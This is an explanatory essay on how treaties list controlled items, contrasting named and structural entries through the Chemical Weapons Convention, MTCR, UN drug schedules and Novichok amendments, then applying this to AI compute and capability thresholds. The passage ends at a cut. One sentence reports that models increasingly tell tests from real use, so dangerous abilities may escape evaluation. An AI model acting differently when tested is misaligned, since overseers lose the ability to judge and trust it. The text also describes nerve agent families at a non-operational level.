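# Named items or defined classes: how treaties and laws list what they control

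## What a controlled list does and how its entries can be written

A treaty that restricts dangerous goods usually has two parts. The articles contain the promises governments make to each other, and an annex or schedule at the back lists the goods those promises cover. For example, the *Chemical Weapons Convention* has twenty-four articles that ban chemical weapons and set up an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its Annex on Chemicals sorts toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them, into three schedules.

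Some lists have no treaty behind them. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a group of countries that restrain their exports of missiles and missile parts, and its guidelines are an informal standard, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020). Such a list gains legal force when governments copy it into their own law. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) does this for goods with both civilian and military uses. It binds every EU member state directly and implements five international arrangements, including the MTCR and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Copying takes time. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) traces the missile changes to an MTCR annex of 14 March 2024, twenty months before the EU list came out on 14 November 2025.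 The only change marked in that edition of the MTCR annex was to the entry on maraging steel, a very strong alloy.

### What follows from a listing

The consequences of listing vary widely from one list to the next. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, listing a chemical mainly leads to declarations and inspections. According to a note at the head of the schedules, they identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The ban itself is in the convention's articles. In a brief to the Hong Kong Legislative Council, officials said that implementing the convention requires a power to ban and seize the weapons, controls on the production of scheduled chemicals, a duty on manufacturers and laboratories to provide information for annual declarations, and access for international inspectors. The declaration duty extends beyond the schedules to facilities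 for "unscheduled discrete organic chemicals", a broad category of carbon compounds, according to *Fundamental Provisions* by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention.

Exporting an item on a control list usually requires a licence, which a government may refuse. Breaking the rule brings a penalty, and the UK government's *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) changed both the lists and the fines for certain offences. Drug law goes further, and in many countries a court can imprison a person for possessing a substance listed on a schedule.

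How much error is tolerable in an entry depends on which of these consequences it carries. Triethanolamine is a common ingredient of detergents and toiletries, and it is also a starting material for nitrogen mustard, a blister agent. It is listed in Schedule 3 of the convention, which requires the declaration of any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year. A soap manufacturer can tolerate that requirement, but if the same entry made possession a crime, anyone who owned a shampoo containing the chemical would be an offender. Omissions are also more serious in a ban, because a missing item may be legal to sell, whereas an item missing from a declaration list deprives inspectors of some information.

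### Named entries and class entries

The simplest entry, a named entry, lists one item. Schedule 3 begins with phosgene, a choking gas with industrial uses, and gives its number in the Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS) registry, a catalogue of known chemicals. Even a named entry needs a rule for what counts as the same item. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) notes that CAS numbers cannot serve as unique identifiers, because some forms of a listed chemical have different numbers, and mixtures that contain it may also have different numbers. The annex therefore controls any chemical with the same structural formula, whatever its name.

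A class entry, also called a generic entry, controls everything that meets a definition, including things that nobody has made yet. Drafters can choose from four main kinds of definition.

A structural definition describes what the members are made of or how they are built. One entry in Schedule 2 covers chemicals in which a phosphorus atom is bonded to one methyl, ethyl or propyl group and to no other carbon atoms, except those in Schedule 1 and one exempted pesticide. The OPCW's chart *Scheduled Chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* shows phosgene, a named entry, as a complete molecule. It shows a chemical family as a skeleton with letters at some of the corners and a key to the groups each letter can stand for.

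A functional definition classifies an item by what it can do under test, such as how far a missile flies, while an effect-based definition classifies it by what its use does to people or the environment. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm humans or animals through its action on life processes, wherever it comes from. The United Kingdom's blanket ban on psychoactive substances also defines what it covers by effect.

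The last kind is a purpose criterion, which controls an item according to what its holder intends to do with it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. Phosgene is therefore lawful in a factory that turns it into other compounds, but it is a chemical weapon if it is meant for filling shells. Because intentions are hard to inspect, the convention also requires the types and quantities of the chemical to fit the permitted purpose, which is easier to check.

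Most real lists mix these types. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses names, structures, effects and purposes, sometimes within one provision. For instance, it defines a riot control agent as any chemical not listed in a schedule that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects which soon wear off. That definition is based on effects, but each state must declare the agents it holds by name, formula and registry number. A hybrid designation, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, combines a general criterion with a list of named members and a rule on which of the two prevails.

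### Range and payload

The MTCR's best-known entry is a functional definition. It covers complete rocket systems that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg over a range of at least 300 km, and a parallel entry covers drones and cruise missiles. Both entries are in Category I, the more tightly controlled part of the annex, and member governments apply a strong presumption of denial to exports in this category. They have more latitude over Category II, which includes systems that reach 300 km with a lighter load. Because the rocket entry doesn't name specific missiles, it already covers any future design that meets both thresholds.

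The MTCR annex defines payload and range over several pages. Payload is the total mass that the vehicle can carry or deliver, excluding what it uses to stay in flight. For a ballistic missile whose re-entry vehicle separates, the payload includes that vehicle, its munitions and any decoys that also separate. Range is the greatest distance the system can travel in stable flight, measured along the Earth's surface, with full tanks, a standard atmosphere and no wind. For a rocket, assessors use the trajectory that takes it farthest. For a drone, they use the most fuel-efficient flight profile and count the one-way distance, so a drone that can fly 200 km out and 200 km back has a range of at least 400 km. Assessors disregard operating restrictions and the reach of the radio link.

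These rules exist because a seller can describe the same missile in more than one way. Suppose a maker advertises a missile as carrying 700 kg over 280 km. The advertised range is below the 300 km threshold for Category I, but with a 500 kg payload the missile might well fly farther than 300 km, which would put it in that category. The annex therefore requires governments to take account of the trade-off between range and payload when they review a sale. *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a chapter of a handbook to the annex, warns that a missile's inherent capability may differ greatly from the manufacturer's specifications or from the buyer's intended use. It also explains that missiles with lighter payloads are controlled because chemical and biological weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, have no substantial minimum weight.

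The definition also covers peaceful machines. Space launchers fall under Category I because, according to the MTCR's website, their technology is virtually identical to a ballistic missile's. MTCR members state, however, that they do not mean to impede national space programmes. Even precise figures do not determine how governments will treat an item that meets them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that in July 2020 the United States reinterpreted the guidelines and began to treat selected Category I drones with top speeds below 800 km per hour as Category II, partly to sell more of them.

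### Three ways an entry can fail

An entry can miss harmful items, catch harmless ones, or leave people unable to tell what it covers. An invented example shows all three failures.

Suppose a country wants to control garden sprays that kill bees. Of ten sprays, only Sprays 1 to 4 kill bees. Spray 4 reaches the shops a year after the law takes effect. Sprays 1 to 6 have the same ring of atoms in their active ingredient. Sprays 1 and 2 kill within hours, while Sprays 3 and 4 take several weeks, which makes it easier for their makers to blame something else. Spray 5 made bees sluggish in one laboratory but had no effect in another.

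| Wording of the entry | Harmful sprays it misses | Harmless sprays it catches | Sprays in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sprays 1, 2 and 3" | 4 | none | none |
| "Any spray whose active ingredient contains the ring" | none | 5 and 6 | none |
| "Any spray dangerous to bees" | none on paper | none on paper | 3, 4 and 5 |
| "Any spray that kills half of 100 bees within 48 hours at the dose on the label" | 3 and 4 | none | none |

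An entry's coverage is the share of harmful items it catches, including future ones. The list of names has a coverage of three in four. The ring entry has a coverage of four in four, but it also has overreach, the control of items that do not pose the harm in question. The entry about danger has full coverage and no overreach in the first two columns, because by definition it covers all the harmful sprays and no others. However, it lacks a membership test, a procedure for deciding whether a particular item falls inside the class, so neither a shopkeeper holding Spray 3 nor an inspector can find out whether the sale is legal.

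Adding a test, as the last row does, removes the dispute but lets the two slow poisons through. A longer test would catch them, but it would cost more and leave more room to argue about what else could have killed the bees. Fixing one failure often brings back another in this way, though how serious the new failure is depends on the items. If the makers of Spray 4 had found an ingredient without the ring, the ring entry would also have missed it. If the law required only a warning label, few people would mind about Sprays 5 and 6.

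### What an AI entry would refer to

An AI treaty would need its own entries, and drafting them requires a few technical terms. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of connected nodes, and their weights are the numbers that set how strongly the nodes connect. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly using examples. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them. A model is distinct from the product built around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface and other software.

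Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled, not its speed. Large training runs use on the order of 10^26 FLOP. Developers can estimate the number before they begin, which makes it attractive to regulators, but there is no agreed standard for what to count. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data.

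Compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do. More compute reduces a model's prediction errors smoothly, but practical abilities can arrive in jumps. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. By one estimate in the article, their effect is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. If that rate held for three years, the same performance would need about a sixteenth of the original compute.

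Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data, to suit it to a task or to improve it generally. It changes the weights and usually needs far less compute than pre-training. Anyone listing models by name would have to decide when a fine-tuned model is still the same model, the same difficulty that arises with CAS numbers. Under California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have counted as a distinct model, and one fine-tuned with less as a derivative of the original.

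A capability evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results on standard tests do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Results also depend on conditions, since the same model may do better with more computing time per answer or with software that lets it plan and use tools. The missile annex deals with a similar problem by specifying the fuel, wind and trajectory.

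The same types of entry apply to AI. A treaty that listed GPT-5 would contain a named entry. A limit on training compute would be a structural definition, since compute is a fact about how developers built the model. A capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability at which a rule begins to apply, would be a functional definition. People disagree, for chemicals and drugs as much as for AI, about which wording to choose when some of the items that will matter in five years do not exist yet. Supporters of names care most that everyone knows what the law covers, while supporters of classes care most about covering the next variant before it does harm. Part of the dispute is over values, such as how much harmless activity a society should burden to stop one dangerous item. Much of it, though, is about how class definitions have worked in practice, and the older lists provide evidence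 on that.

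## The case for naming each item

The United Nations has controlled drugs by name for more than sixty years. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 covers drugs with effects like those of opium, cocaine and cannabis, and the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 covers later drugs such as amphetamines. Each convention has four schedules with controls of varying strictness, and a substance is normally added to one only after its own review and vote. In the late 1990s Spain proposed adding whole classes of related chemicals to the 1971 schedules. The World Health Organization (WHO) and several governments objected, making many of the arguments for naming each substance.

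### One substance, one vote

A member state or WHO starts the process by notifying the UN Secretary-General of a substance and sending supporting evidence. The Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, an independent WHO panel, then reviews the substance. According to WHO (2026), the committee evaluates evidence on pharmacology, toxicology, epidemiology, dependence potential and therapeutic value.

The decision then passes to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments. Its members vote on each substance separately, by show of hands, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020). A simple majority of those voting is enough under the 1961 convention, while the 1971 convention requires two-thirds of the members, or 36 votes. The Commission can reject WHO's advice under either treaty. But it cannot add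 a substance to the 1961 schedules unless WHO recommends it, and under the 1971 convention it must accept WHO's medical and scientific findings.

A review of this kind can end without a recommendation for control. UNODC reports that in November 2017 the committee examined 16 substances and recommended 12 for control. In June 2014 it declined to recommend 4-MEC, a stimulant, because it had too little data on dependence, abuse and public health risk. It later changed its advice, and a paper from the United Nations (2016) lists 4-MEC among the substances recommended for Schedule II of the 1971 convention. Critics can call the two-year delay a waste, while defenders can argue that the committee was waiting until it had grounds to act.

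Members of one chemical family can also differ in their uses. UNODC describes fentanyl and its analogues as variations on a single core structure. Doctors use four of them for severe pain and in anaesthesia, but many of the others never reached the market. The committee has to judge therapeutic value, among other things, and cannot infer it from a substance's structure.

### The objections to Spain's proposal

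Spain wanted Schedules I and II of the 1971 convention to cover the isomers, esters and ethers of every listed substance, along with their salts. It also wanted them to cover any modified version of a listed substance that had similar effects. Spain wanted these changes because traffickers were altering the molecules of listed drugs, and Spanish courts and forensic experts had no legal basis for acting against the new versions. Spain argued that waiting for individual additions caused human suffering.

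WHO advised against controlling esters, ethers and analogues collectively. The United Nations' *Changes in the scope of control of substances* (1999) reproduces governments' replies. Bulgaria, Tunisia and Turkey backed Spain, while China, Finland, Italy, Japan and Switzerland sided with WHO, as did Germany in a reply published a month later. China argued that the related substances differed in their potential for dependence and abuse. India replied that it knew of no abuse of them, which conflicted with what Spain was seeing on its own drug market.

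The Netherlands gave the fullest answer, estimating that the proposal could add to Schedules I and II "literally hundreds of thousands of substances" that WHO had not examined. The convention has four schedules so that the controls can match the danger, but all of these substances would go into the first two. The Dutch government expected that police and policymakers would find it harder to focus on the most harmful drugs, and that countries would dispute what counted as an analogue and reach different answers.

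The figure is less alarming than it seems, because most of those substances had probably never been made and controlling them would have burdened nobody. The Dutch point about review does not depend on the number. If the law already covers a substance when it first appears, nobody has to show that it is dangerous, and WHO's committee has less reason to investigate whether it is.

The Netherlands also objected that the proposal would change the nature and scope of the convention, so Spain should have used the separate procedure for amending the treaty. By ratifying the convention, governments had consented to a system in which each new substance needed a review and a vote. Under the Spanish clause, a newly made substance could in effect come under control without either.

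This complaint also matters because changes to the treaty schedules affect domestic law. The EU's framework decision on drug trafficking, which sets minimum rules on crimes and penalties, defines a drug by reference to the two UN conventions, so changes to the schedules directly alter the scope of EU law, as the European Commission points out. In the United States, the health department must publish a summary of each proposal under the 1971 convention and invite comments from interested persons. Its resulting recommendation binds the American delegate, according to the Federal Register (2024). A drug company or a university can comment usefully on a named compound but would struggle to do so on compounds that nobody has made.

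Consent here doesn't give a state a veto. A state can be outvoted, and one without a seat on the Commission can't vote at all, though it can submit comments and ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision. But because each substance is named, every government knows which ones it has to control.

### How far a name already stretches

Named entries in the drug conventions cover more than the substances they name. Schedule I of the 1961 convention extends to the isomers, esters, ethers and salts of the drugs it lists, with some exceptions. Isomers have the same atoms as the drug in a different arrangement. Esters and ethers carry an extra group of atoms attached through an oxygen atom. Heroin, which also has its own entry, is an ester of morphine. Salts form when a drug reacts with an acid, as in cocaine hydrochloride, the usual powder. Without such a clause, a trafficker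 could evade the law by making a simple chemical change that left the drug's effect much the same.

The schedules of the 1971 convention covered salts but not esters or ethers, and Spain wanted to add those before going further. WHO accepted a small part of the request and recommended that Schedule I cover stereoisomers, which have the same atoms and bonds but a different arrangement in space. China and the United Kingdom supported this with a slight change of wording. A chemist can work out the stereoisomers of a listed substance from its structure, whereas Spain's clause on analogues would also have required evidence of their effects.

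How much a named entry covers depends on what "isomer" means in the law. The American Schedule I, in eCFR's *Schedules of Controlled Substances*, covers the isomers, esters, ethers and salts of listed opiates if they are "possible within the specific chemical designation". The same list has separate entries and code numbers for ortho-, meta- and para-fluorofentanyl, which differ only in where a fluorine atom sits on one ring. In the schedule's section on hallucinogens, "isomer" expressly includes positional isomers, so one entry there can cover all three such variants of a compound. Of the 121 opiates on the July 2026 list, more than fifty have "fentanyl" in their names. Named entries are easy to look up, but the government may have to add a new one when a chemist moves a single atom.

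### Names at the border

The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of 42 countries and the EU, coordinates export controls against chemical and biological weapons. Its list of chemical weapons precursors names items more strictly than the drug conventions do. The list has 89 entries, each giving one chemical by name and CAS number, according to *Expanding the Australia Group's Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2023).

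Naming each item suits the export control officers who use the list. They usually have little training in chemistry, work under time pressure and have instructions to keep trade moving, but they can compare the name or number on a shipping document with the list. They could not do this with entry 2B10 in Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which describes a family of nerve agent precursors without individual names or numbers. The convention's schedules can use such entries because their main readers are OPCW inspectors and officials, who know enough chemistry to interpret them.

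Costanzi and colleagues favour adding families of chemicals to the Australia Group list, and they use one family to show which chemicals are missed when each is listed by name. The family has a fixed core with two variable positions, each of which can hold one of four chemical groups. That gives ten basic molecules, and 84 known chemicals once salts and other variants are included. The list covers one of the ten, the ingredient for the nerve agent VX, and needs two entries to do so because it names the hydrochloride salt separately.

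When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it declared 25 tons of another member of the family, which can be used to make two close relatives of VX. Costanzi and colleagues suggest that Syria may have turned to this chemical because it had trouble obtaining the listed one. If they are right, listing one chemical made it harder to obtain, but Syria got around the restriction by using an unlisted relative. The evidence for that motive is thin, but the list clearly left a gap by omitting this chemical.

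A second gap followed the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury in 2018. The attackers used a Novichok nerve agent that the convention's schedules did not cover. In December 2019 the convention's members agreed to add two large families of such agents, among other entries. Soon afterwards the Australia Group added 24 precursors by name, including 17 amidines, a type of nitrogen compound. The two families allow carbon groups of up to ten atoms in certain positions, but the named amidines stop at three. Some combinations within that smaller range are also missing. Four of them have no CAS number because nobody has reported making them, so an officer checking by number would have nothing to match.

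Even for known chemicals, CAS numbers have the weakness described in the missile annex. In the OPCW's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board*, the organisation's scientific advisers accept them only as an aid to declaration and verification. A chemical can also have many synonyms, so a named list is not foolproof. It is still easier for an officer to use than a chemical family, though Costanzi and colleagues argue that software could remove much of the difference.

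Because the Australia Group has fewer members, it can amend its list more easily than the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can amend their schedules. It can therefore add a dangerous chemical by name while those parties are still negotiating.

### The charge of slowness

The usual complaint about named lists is that they fall behind, and the UN's figures support it. By 6 August 2026, 155 countries and territories had reported 1,525 new psychoactive substances to the UN's early warning system (UNODC, 2026). UNODC's *What are NPS?* puts the number under international control at 79 up to October 2024. The Commission added five in March 2025 (WHO, 2025) and three more in March 2026, bringing the total to 87, or about 6 per cent of those reported.

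That percentage makes the list look worse than it is, because the 1,525 substances include every one that countries have ever reported, and many have since disappeared. UNODC says a new substance lasts less than two years on average in a national market. Defenders of naming can reasonably argue that a worldwide ban should be reserved for substances that persist and do serious harm.

Some substances wait years for international control. MDMB-FUBINACA, a synthetic cannabinoid, first appeared in reports in 2015 and has since turned up in 26 countries, but its control takes effect on 25 November 2026, according to UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026). The formal procedure accounts for little of that delay. WHO's committee reviewed the substance on 20–22 October 2025, thirteen months before the control date, according to UNODC's *World Health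 Organization recommends three NPS for scheduling* (2026). Two opioids from the same review came under control in seven months, because decisions under the 1961 convention take effect as soon as governments receive them, while those under the 1971 convention take another 180 days.

Most of the eleven years passed before the review. The evidence may have been weak for much of that time, since detections rose from 5 in 2023 to 18 in 2024. National governments did not have to wait, and the American schedule already names the substance.

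Defenders of naming each item propose to speed up the procedure and keep the entries narrow. CND Blog's *CND Intersessional* (2024), a set of informal notes on a UN debate, records one speaker who conceded that international scheduling is reactive but denied that the treaties are out of date. The speaker wanted governments to make more use of provisional control. The 1961 convention allows the Commission to order countries to apply Schedule I controls to a substance while it is under review. The 1971 convention requires governments to consider provisional measures of their own if the first evidence points to Schedule I or II.

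National law can change even faster. The speaker cited emergency scheduling in the United States, which is temporary because American courts require due process. In Indonesia, according to the notes, the health ministry can often add a substance within a month, but until it does, the police cannot legally act against it.

Listing substances quickly weakens the argument from evidence. The Transnational Institute, a research organisation critical of the UN drug control system, warns that provisional controls bypass scientific review. The objection is fair, but a mistake does limited damage because it affects one substance and the full review can correct it. An error in the wording of a class could affect every member, including some that nobody has studied.

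Governments can also name several likely variants at once. In 2023 the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which assesses drug precursors for the UN, proposed controlling one precursor together with eight of its esters (*Notification from the President of the International Narcotics Control Board*, 2023). A parallel proposal covered an ester of another precursor and six further esters. None of the 58 governments that had replied by November 2023 objected (INCB, 2023). This approach lets the list cover a few variants before traffickers turn to them, and every government can still read each name before it votes.

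None of these measures does much to increase the number of full reviews. WHO's committee next meets on 19–22 October 2026, and UNODC's *Five new psychoactive substances and two medicines under review* (2026) lists five new substances for critical review. Countries reported 110 substances for the first time in 2025/6. Five well-chosen reviews may be enough if most of those substances disappear within a couple of years, but if many persist, a quicker vote will not help with the ones that never reach the committee.

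## The case for structural families: the Chemical Weapons Convention

A family entry describes a group of related chemicals by their structure, so a new member comes under control on the day a chemist first makes it, without waiting for a review. The Chemical Weapons Convention has used such entries since it came into force in 1997. The first entry alone covers the nerve agents sarin and soman and many related chemicals.

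### Reading entry 1.A.1

OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024) reproduces the official wording for diplomats: "O-Alkyl (≤C10, incl. cycloalkyl) alkyl (Me, Et, n-Pr or i-Pr)-phosphonofluoridates". The phrase is easiest to read from the end.

Phosphonofluoridates are chemicals that share the same core, a phosphorus atom bonded to one fluorine atom, two oxygen atoms and one carbon group. A chemical with a different core is outside the family, however dangerous it is.

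The middle phrase, "alkyl (Me, Et, n-Pr or i-Pr)", describes the carbon group attached to the phosphorus. An alkyl group contains only carbon and hydrogen, with single bonds between the carbons. The abbreviations limit the choice to four groups: methyl (one carbon atom), ethyl (two) and the two forms of propyl (three each).

The opening phrase describes a second alkyl group, which joins the core through one of the oxygen atoms (hence the "O"). The limit on this group is much looser. It can have up to ten carbons, in a straight chain, a branched chain or a ring ("cycloalkyl"). Sarin and soman have the same group on the phosphorus and differ only in the one on the oxygen.

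The entry gives no total for the family, but simple arithmetic from its wording supplies one. The number of possible alkyl groups rises quickly with size, because a longer chain can branch in more ways. Leaving out rings, the numbers are:

| Carbon atoms | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible groups | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 17 | 39 | 89 | 211 | 507 | 879 |

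Any of the 879 groups on the oxygen can combine with any of the four on the phosphorus, so the family has 4 × 879 = 3,516 members. Including ring-shaped groups would add more. Counting mirror-image forms separately would at least double the total, though the OPCW's scientific advisers consider all such forms of a listed chemical to belong to the same schedule.

Governments declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals across all three schedules between 1997 and the end of 2023, according to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*. This one entry covers more than that. A longer OPCW database holds 35,942 scheduled chemicals, but it can't be complete either, because entry 1.A.3, the family that includes VX, has more variable positions, and the same method gives it 35,200 members before counting rings and salts. Most of these chemicals have probably never been made.

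Under a general rule in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, when an entry offers a choice of groups in two places, every possible combination counts as listed unless the schedules expressly exempt it. *Scheduled Toxic Chemicals and Precursors*, the list attached to Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, repeats the rule, so a particular combination doesn't need its own entry in British law either.

### A wider family, with an exemption

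Schedule 2 has a much looser family, entry 2.B.4, which is aimed at ingredients. Its core is little more than phosphorus bonded to one small carbon group. OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) shows the structure, in which the other positions on the phosphorus can hold any group that does not attach through carbon. Entry 1.A.1 stops at ten carbons, but entry 2.B.4 sets no limit on the size of these other groups.

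The bond is a sensible criterion because sarin, soman and VX all contain it, and anyone making them needs a source of it. But it also occurs in ordinary products, including flame retardants, so a class this broad still needs named entries, at least to exempt particular chemicals. The pesticide fonofos meets the definition, so the drafters exempted it by name. Entry 2.B.11, another family of precursors, has two such exemptions.

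A chemical that fits both this entry and one in Schedule 1, which has the strictest controls, counts as a Schedule 1 chemical. This overlap mattered when the convention's members had to deal with a group of nerve agents left out of the original schedules.

### The agents that the schedules missed

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok agents during the Cold War, and Western governments knew of the programme by the 1990s. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that those governments did not raise the agents in the treaty negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon. The schedules therefore omitted them. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered the agents in 2011 but could not confirm any of the published claims about what they were.

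In March 2018, Sergei Skripal and his daughter were attacked with a nerve agent in Salisbury. That June, a couple in nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. The schedules had not changed in the twenty-one years since the convention took effect.

The gap in the schedules was narrower than most accounts suggest. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, points out that some of the chemicals governments proposed for Schedule 1 already met the definition in entry 2.B.4, because they had a bond between phosphorus and a small carbon group. The agent reportedly used in Salisbury belongs to a related family that lacks this bond, so even the broadest entry in the schedules did not cover it.

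Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed two large families in October 2018. Each has four variable positions, most of which can hold any alkyl group of up to ten carbons, and two of these can also hold hydrogen. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW during these events, calculates the size of such a family, leaving out rings, as 880 × 880 × 386,760, or about 300 billion molecules. (There are 386,760 ways to choose two groups from 879 when the order does not matter and both can be the same.) The entries also cover salts without restricting what the other half of the salt can be, so strictly the number of molecules covered has no upper limit.

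Russia's rival proposal covered the same two cores but allowed only one or two carbons in each position, which gave seven chemicals in all. The proposal also added three groups, one of which the OPCW's staff judged not to meet the criteria for Schedule 1. The Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body, backed the joint proposal in January 2019 and rejected the Russian package in February. Russia then objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both to the full conference of members. Russia dropped the disputed group in September, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted the joint proposal and the rest of the Russian package by consensus.

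The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the OPCW formally notified its members, according to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). They added four entries:

| Entry | What it covers | How it is written | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.A.13 | Novichok agents with a carbon group directly on the phosphorus | Family | The three sponsors; Russia proposed a small part of it |
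| 1.A.14 | Novichok agents without that bond, reportedly including the one used in Salisbury | Family | The three sponsors; Russia proposed a small part of it |
| 1.A.15 | One further Novichok agent | Single chemical | Russia |
| 1.A.16 | Carbamates, which are chemically unrelated to the Novichoks | Two families | Russia |

The new controls came 27 months after the Salisbury attack, about as long as the UN drug system took to recommend 4-MEC for control. A family entry is therefore no quicker to adopt than a named one, but it saves time later because a variant within the family needs no new decision.

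A broad family can also cover a secret chemical weapon without identifying it, an advantage that drug lists rarely need. Adding an agent by name makes its identity public, and worries about spreading such knowledge came up repeatedly in the 2018 and 2019 discussions. The two examples that the three sponsors attached to their families were among the largest molecules the wording allowed, and neither had appeared in the open literature on Novichoks.

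Entry 1.A.15 shows the weakness of listing a single chemical. Costanzi and Koblentz wrote in April 2020, before the entry took effect, that it should cover the whole family around its one chemical, because it would otherwise miss close relatives. They also warned that the schedules still omitted another family of Novichoks. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a nerve agent, and samples taken at Germany's request showed a chemical that no schedule covered. According to the OPCW's report, its structure combined features of entries 1.A.14 and 1.A.15.

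Kelle rightly concludes from this that no list will ever be complete, but a wider definition might well have included the new agent, which resembled the chemicals that the members had just listed. The warning about uncovered relatives was four months old. The members do not seem to have acted on the advice since then. In May 2025, the table on Costanzi Research, the chemist's website on control lists, still showed 1.A.15 as a single chemical.

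### Why an unlisted agent is still a chemical weapon

The poison used on Navalny was still illegal, and so was the one used in Salisbury two years before its family was added to Schedule 1. Under the general purpose criterion in Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone intends to use its toxicity to harm people or animals, whether or not it appears in a schedule. The drafters could therefore leave a chemical out of the schedules without making its use as a weapon lawful.

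Unlisted chemicals are not subject to routine checking. Once a chemical is in Schedule 1, a government must declare any facility that makes it above small research quantities, giving the location and a detailed technical description. It must also report each year on the facility's past and planned activities. Inspectors visit soon after the first declaration. Governments must also notify the OPCW when they transfer the chemical to another country. Before 7 June 2020, a defence laboratory could lawfully have made a Novichok agent to test protective equipment without its government having to report the work under these rules.

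Governments have declared 2,236 chemicals, including 84 from the new Schedule 1 entries, so the amendment has given inspectors information they did not have before. Those 84 are a tiny sample of the families, but they outnumber the seven chemicals that Russia first wanted to list from the two main families.

The duties apply only to facilities that still exist. In April 2018, a month after the Salisbury attack, Russia announced it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where former Soviet weapons scientists say the Novichoks originated. Costanzi and Koblentz note that if the buildings were gone by June 2020, Russia would not have to declare them under the new entries. Russia denies ever having made the agents.

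Other provisions of the convention reach a little beyond the schedules. Its definition of a weapons production facility, which NACWC reproduces, includes plants that made an unlisted chemical suitable for weapons if that chemical has no permitted use above one tonne a year. Plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals also file general declarations. But neither provision would lead an inspector to look for a particular unlisted nerve agent.

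Enforcing the ban on such an agent therefore depends on governments being willing to accuse each other. After the Navalny poisoning, 45 countries used a clarification procedure in the convention to put four questions to Russia in October 2021. Russia sent back a long set of documents that, in Kelle's account, did not address the questions, and 55 countries repeated the request the following month. They could then have demanded a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest tool, but had not done so when Kelle wrote in 2022. By contrast, a declaration under Schedule 1 is due every year, whether or not anyone makes an accusation.

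The convention needs both Article II, which defines chemical weapons by purpose, and the schedules, which list chemicals by structure. Without Article II, the agent used in Salisbury would have been legal, because the schedules did not cover it. The schedules give inspectors specific chemicals to count, so they don't have to rely on asking plant operators what they intend to do with their chemicals.

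### Fixed and checkable

Defenders of structural families argue that a chemical's structure is the best basis for an entry because it does not change with circumstances. Sarin has the same structure in a factory, a laboratory or a shell, but its effect depends on the dose and the victim, and its purpose depends on who holds it. A government can work out from entry 1.A.1 today what it will have to declare in ten years, including chemicals that nobody has made yet.

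A laboratory can also check a chemical's structure without knowing the politics. After the OPCW sent a team to Salisbury, several independent laboratories analysed the samples and confirmed that the chemical matched the one Britain had reported. The OPCW did not call it a Novichok in its report or identify who had made it. Russia disputed almost everything else about the case, but in November 2019 it joined the consensus to list the family the chemical reportedly belongs to.

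The check requires someone who can understand the entry, which is a drawback at a border even if software can help. This matters less for Schedule 1, because the people filling in the declarations usually made the chemical themselves.

### Does structure predict harm?

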